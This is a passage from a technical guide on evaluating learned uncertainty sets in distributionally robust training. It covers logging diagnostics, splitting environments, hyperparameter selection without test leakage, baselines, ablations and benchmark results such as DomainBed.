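Further results from Shen and colleagues suggest that learning the uncertainty set doesn't have to make training less stable. When they chose the radius and smoothing coefficient by grid search, worst-group accuracy on digits, photographs and comments varied between runs by 0.7, 2.5 and 6.5 points. With one learned radius per group, it varied less on the digits and comments and slightly more on the photographs. In a second method, for data without group labels, they learned the smoothing coefficient instead of fixing it at 1. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 71.7%, from 73.3% to 76.7% and from 68.0% to 68.2%. These gains are hardly more than noise,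 so the fixed value would probably have been good enough.

None of these experiments learned covariate weights from a loss gap, so they support the individual remedies, not a complete recipe for SAL.

### What to log

Most of the failures can be detected well before the final accuracy drops. Separate quantities are more helpful for finding a fault than a single combined number, such as the outer objective plus the remaining inner error. A combined number is useful in proofs, and *A Single-Loop Bilevel Deep Learning Method for Optimal Control of Obstacle Problems* uses one. The warning signs below are rules of thumb based on the examples above.

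| Quantity to log | Warning sign | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss with the usual and with twice the number of ascent steps | Differs by more than a few per cent | Raise $\lambda$, or recompute it from a fixed radius |
| Perturbation size per variable | Highly weighted variables move the most | Scale the ascent step by $1/w_j^2$ |
| Average transport cost of the perturbations | Falls steadily towards zero | Check the outer objective for set collapse |
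| Model and adversary losses | Regular oscillation that gets larger | Restart each ascent from the original inputs, or use look-ahead steps |
| Size of the training gradient just before each outer step | Grows from round to round | Take more inner steps or a smaller outer step |
| Cosine between successive hypergradients | Often close to −1 | Reduce the outer step, then smooth the gap |
| Pair of environments with the largest gap | Changes in most rounds | Smooth the gap, or average over several rounds |
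| Largest covariate weight | Still growing after $R$ has levelled off | Learn $1/w_j^2$, or set an upper limit |
| Inner and outer gradient sizes, with their median | Rare values many times the median | Clip before adding to any moving average |
| $R$ and the weights from at least three random starts | Similar $R$ but different weights | Add weight decay, or select by the highest $R$ |

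## Testing whether a learned set helps

Compared with ordinary training, a method that learns its uncertainty set usually uses environment labels, gives small environments more weight, and has more settings to tune. Any of these differences can improve results, so beating ordinary training doesn't show that the learned set caused the gain. A fair test keeps the final test environments out of every decision and compares the method with alternatives that each lack one of its parts.

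### Splitting the environments

The split should divide whole environments, not just examples, into three groups:

1. Environments for the model, on which the inner problem trains $\theta$.
2. Environments for the set, on which the outer objective $R$ judges the covariate weights or radii. The loss gap needs at least two of them.
3. Environments for the final test, which nobody looks at until every setting is final.

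A reasonable split of ten hospitals between the model, the set and the test would be four, three and three. Learning the set on separate environments matters most for large networks, because they can close the loss gap on their own training data by overfitting. With only five hospitals, the model and the set have to share environments but can still use different examples from them. One then repeats the procedure with each hospital in turn as the test.

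Some settings, such as $\alpha$, need a criterion other than $R$. For any given model, lowering $\alpha$ can only lower $R$, so minimising $R$ over $\alpha$ would always give $\alpha = 0$. The same criterion can also be used to choose the multiplier $\lambda$ and the number of training steps.

### Validation data from the training environments

The usual criterion is the loss on held-out examples from the training environments. In the two-environment example with strengths 1 and −0.5, pooled least squares has a held-out loss of 0.34 and the stable predictor has 0.50, so selecting by this loss gives the unstable model. In a new environment with strength −2, their losses are 2.64 and 0.50. More validation data would not help, because the validation loss estimates the same pooled loss that ordinary training minimises. Weighting the two environments equally reverses the ranking here (0.64 against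 0.50), but not when the strengths are 1 and 0.5 (0.35 against 0.50).

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, measured how much the criterion matters. They trained every method with 20 random settings and then picked a setting in three ways. The table gives percentage accuracy on the coloured digits, averaged over three choices of test environment.

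| How they picked the setting | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Leaving out one training environment at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Validation data from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

In two of the three environments colour usually agrees with the label, and in the third it usually disagrees. When the third is the test environment, relying on colour improves the score on all the validation data. Scores of about 73% in two environments and 10% in the third would give an average of 52%.

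### Tuning on the test environments

IRM's good result in the last row of the table depends on settings that could not have been chosen without labelled test data. Access to the test environment also helps some methods more than others. On the coloured digits, it adds 18.4 points for IRM and 6.5 for ordinary training. Across all seven DomainBed datasets, it moves IRM from 1.0 point below ordinary training to 0.3 points above. IRM gains most, probably because its penalty strength changes the model so much. A learned set has similar settings in $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, so we should expect it to benefit in the same way.

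Part of the advantage of trying more settings is luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each test score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 scores 1.9 points above the true value on average, while the best of 5 scores 1.2 points above it. A new method with 20 settings would therefore seem to beat an equally good baseline with 5 by 0.7 points on average.

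In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the leak from choosing settings on test data, using two large image datasets with six environments each. They trained on three environments and tested on the other three, then compared the best test accuracy of any setting with the test accuracy of the setting chosen by ordinary validation. The difference was between 0.07 and 1.26 points when they considered one test environment at a time, and it shrank by 35% to 79% when they used a single setting for all three. They also warn that researchers can leak test information by narrowing the search range to values that worked on the test data earlier.

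Tuning on test environments is still common. The main results of *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) depend on it. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that hardly anyone would deploy a model without checking it on a little target data. This is a fair point about deployment, and the paper also reports results with ordinary validation. But if labelled target data are available, the baselines should also be allowed to train on them, which may well help more than tuning.

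### Leaving out one environment at a time

A better criterion imitates the final test within the environments that are available for training:

1. Fix a list of candidate settings.
2. For each setting and each available environment $e$, learn the set and the model without $e$, and record the loss on $e$.
3. Pick the setting with the lowest average loss over the environments left out.
4. Learn the set and the model again with that setting on all the available environments.

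This criterion probably does poorly on the coloured digits because there are too few environments. One of the three is reserved for testing, which leaves two, so each run in step 2 trains on only one. With a single environment, group DRO is the same as ordinary training, and there is no loss gap to learn from. Step 2 therefore needs at least three environments besides the test environment, and preferably more, since with three each run still has only one gap.

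With few environments, the choice is also very noisy. On the coloured digits, the standard errors over three complete repetitions of the DomainBed study reached 8.5 points with this criterion, but were at most 0.3 points with ordinary validation. Adding more patients per hospital wouldn't fix this. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, present a bound on the error in estimating a model's average loss over all possible environments. Some terms in the bound shrink like $1/\sqrt M$ with the number of environments $M$ and don't depend on the number of examples in each.

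Suppose one setting's average loss is truly 0.05 lower than another's, and the difference varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the differences are roughly normal, leave-one-out selection picks the wrong setting 19% of the time with three environments, 16% with four and 2% with sixteen. Looking at the difference within each environment, instead of comparing two averages, helps because it cancels out the variation caused by some environments being harder for every model.

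The final test has the same limitation. If neither of two methods is better, the one we named in advance as the expected winner still has a one in eight chance of winning in three out of three test environments, and a one in 32 chance of winning in five out of five.

### Baselines

Each baseline removes or replaces one part of the method. The last column of the table gives each baseline's loss in a new environment with strength −0.5, after training on the two-environment example with strengths 1 and 0.5, where 90% of the data come from the first environment. The losses are for unlimited data, and the methods with an uncertainty set can use any penalty strength.

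| Method | What the comparison isolates | Loss at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights, $\alpha=1$ | – | 0.66 |
| Average loss, environments weighted equally | The set, beyond the use of environment labels | 1.12 |
| Ordinary ball, tuned radius | The shape of the set | 1.38 |
| Fixed weights from prior knowledge | Learning the weights instead of choosing them by hand | 0.50 |
| Gap penalty directly on $\theta$, $\alpha=1$ | The adversary | 1.05 |
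| Group DRO | Moving the inputs instead of only reweighting environments | 0.96 |

The learned set beats every baseline in this example except prior knowledge. An analyst who knows that the variable $v$ is unstable can penalise it heavily and get the stable predictor, with a loss of 0.50. Such knowledge is often available. Someone who works with the scanners, for instance, can probably say which measurements depend on them, and asking that person takes less effort than using a bilevel method.

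The ordinary ball can be an unfair baseline. Tuning its radius by $R$ gives zero here, so it reduces to ordinary training on the pooled data, with a loss of 1.38. If the ball weights the two environments equally, the tuned radius is still zero but the loss falls to 1.12. When a learned set is compared with the pooled version, some of the measured gain therefore comes from the weighting rather than the learned shape. The comparisons in the SAL papers have this problem. For a method that learns several set sizes, such as Per-GDRO, the matching baseline uses one tuned size for all groups.

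With only two environments, group DRO is a special case of the gap penalty and doesn't need to be a separate baseline.

Every baseline should get the same number of candidate settings and the same selection rule. Ordinary training deserves as much care as the new method. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) cites work in which better initialisation and training procedures made ordinary training a substantially stronger baseline. Baselines should also be rerun rather than copied from another paper, since the architecture and tuning will differ. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) is a good example, as it runs DomainBed's unmodified ordinary training in its own experiment and chooses the checkpoint without using target data.

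### Ablations

Ablations keep the method and disable one ingredient. In the same example they give the following losses, compared with 0.66 for the full method.

| Ablation | What it removes | Loss at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ | The loss gap, but not the equal weighting in $R$ | 1.16 |
| Shuffled environment labels | All information about the environments | 1.38 |
| Permuted weights | The match between weights and variables | 2.65 |
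| Frozen weights, model retrained from scratch | Effects of the path that training took | 0.66 |

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives a result close to plain equal weighting (1.12), so the gap term produces most of the gain here, unlike at strengths 1 and −0.5.

Shuffling assigns examples to environments at random while keeping each environment's size. The artificial environments then resemble the pooled data, so a method that depends on real differences between environments should lose its advantage. Any advantage that remains comes from something else, such as extra regularisation or a longer search. Random groups usually still differ somewhat, so one should shuffle several times.

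Permuting the learned weights keeps the total amount of protection the same and changes only which variables receive it. In the example, the only other arrangement protects $v$ and is very harmful. With ten variables, one can draw 99 random permutations and train the model once for each. If the assignment made no difference, the original would have a lower loss than all 99 with a probability of 1%. The inputs should be on a common scale, because otherwise a permutation also changes the size of the set.

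When training alternates between updating the set and the model, the most useful check is to retrain the model with the set's final weights frozen. If the inner problem is convex, retraining must give the same model, and a difference means that the original training hadn't converged. For a network, the gain may disappear, which would suggest that changing the set during training had acted as a form of early stopping and that the final set helps little on its own.

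### What to report

Results should include both the average loss over the test environments and the loss in the worst one. In the fault-diagnosis experiment discussed below, ordinary training classifies 69.9% of cases correctly on average, but only 42.3% under the hardest of four operating conditions. The worst result is also noisier. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports both kinds of score with their spreads on five tabular datasets. An ordinary neural network averages 72.14 overall with a spread of 0.70, and 44.67 for the worst case with a spread of 1.72. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, is slightly better on both averages, but its worst-case score is 8 points lower than the network's on one dataset and 7 points higher on another.

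Averaging results within even a single environment can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of the shifted test data in common benchmarks on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Some of these subsets contain more than half of the test examples, although models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to do better on the shifted test data as a whole.

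Several other results belong in the report as well:

- The loss on new examples from the training environments. Robustness usually has a price, and readers need to know how large it is.
- The learned weights from at least five random starts, to show whether the data determine them.
- The coverage on fresh data, for sets that are meant to contain the true distribution or a stated share of outcomes. For sets meant for new hospitals, one can only count how many test hospitals fall inside, which is a very rough estimate.
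- The total training cost, including the search. With 20 settings, five available environments and three repetitions, leave-one-out selection takes 300 runs before the final training. Giving the baselines the same budget is the simplest way to make the comparison fair.

Results for rare groups should be reported with the number of examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately used image datasets with very few exceptions to the misleading pattern. In most of them, the smallest group has 8 training and 2 validation images, so its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If errors are independent, a model with a true accuracy of 60% on that group has a 54% chance of scoring at least as high as one with 80%. Delzer and Bender conclude that tuning becomes unreliable in this setting. The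 setting is probably realistic for medical data, but most published results for group DRO come from datasets with far more validation examples.

### How gains hold up under equal tuning

DomainBed was the first large test of this kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets and trained 45,900 networks. They repeated the whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, so their error margins also include random variation from the search. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules. With ordinary validation, average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 67.2% for the best method, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. Most of group DRO's deficit comes from a single dataset, on which it scored 33.7% and ordinary training scored 41.2%. On the other six, the average difference is 0.4 points.

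Yu and colleagues later re-ran ten methods with two changes. They started from networks pretrained without labels, because the labelled photographs in the usual pretraining data can resemble the test environments, and they used several test environments at once where the datasets allowed it. Group DRO came tenth with one network architecture and eighth with the other, slightly behind ordinary training both times. One recent method fell from third place to eighth and sixth. A method that looks for flat regions of the loss came first in every ranking, 3.3 and 2.0 points ahead of ordinary training. Gains over ordinary training are therefore possible under equal tuning, though the clearest one here doesn't come from an uncertainty set or an invariance penalty.

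Robust training could still be useful despite these rankings. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in most leading benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. Relying on unstable variables does little harm in those benchmarks, so removing those variables gains little. The researchers recommend testing on data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a misleading relation enough to harm the accuracy of models that rely on it.

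The training environments matter just as much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label in the new environment, the standard methods still failed in the environment where it disagrees. When colour disagreed in the new environment too, their worst accuracy came much closer to their typical accuracy. A test of a learned set should therefore include at least one environment where ordinary training clearly fails, and some where it does well, to show how much the protection reduces accuracy.

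The most recent large benchmark covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods on 95 tasks. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, and used data from the training environments for selection. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for three of the comparisons.

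| Task | Ordinary training | Best method | Model trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal, which seems too harsh for the first two rows. They also found that a method's success on one task is weak evidence of success on another, which is more worrying for anyone who has to choose one. The best method in the first row came last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training.

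In Delzer and Bender's study, methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and the other standard baseline. However, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO only to correct an already biased model, not to train one from the start, so this is not quite a test of its usual form.

### Overfitting during robust training

Which method performs best can also depend on when training stops. In robust overfitting, accuracy on perturbed test data peaks partway through training and then falls, while the training loss keeps improving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SAL, showed in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this also happens in Wasserstein training. They trained networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and attacked the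 test images with perturbations too small for people to notice. Their method enlarges the Wasserstein ball by also letting the adversary reweight the perturbed examples within a Kullback–Leibler limit, which guards against sampling error. The table gives the accuracy on attacked test images, in percent.

| Method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.9 | 45.2 |
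| Wasserstein training | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| Wasserstein training with reweighting | 52.0 | 48.6 |

The new method's accuracy is 2.0 points higher than that of ordinary Wasserstein training at the last epoch, but 1.3 points lower at the best epoch. The same reversal occurs with a larger network. The best-epoch results are biased upward for all the methods, because they are the highest accuracies on the test data. A proper comparison would choose the epoch for every method by its accuracy on attacked validation images.

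The same problem applies to learned sets. If the set shrinks late in training, the method may overfit less than one with a fixed set, and a comparison at the last epoch would make that gain look like an effect of the set's shape. The experiment doesn't test a learned set, because its program adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training only to keep the average perturbation close to a fixed radius. The experiment also concerns deliberate attacks, not differences between environments.

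There seems to be no published independent comparison of learned and fixed uncertainty sets under equal tuning, although one may exist outside the well-known benchmarks. The only distributionally robust method tested in DomainBed and in Delzer and Bender's study is group DRO, whose set is fixed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares 19 methods on tabular data, the kind best suited to covariate weights, but its robust methods are group DRO and two that reweight examples within a fixed set. The only direct comparisons come from researchers who developed learned sets, such as Guo, who found that a learned and a fixed radius performed almost equally well.
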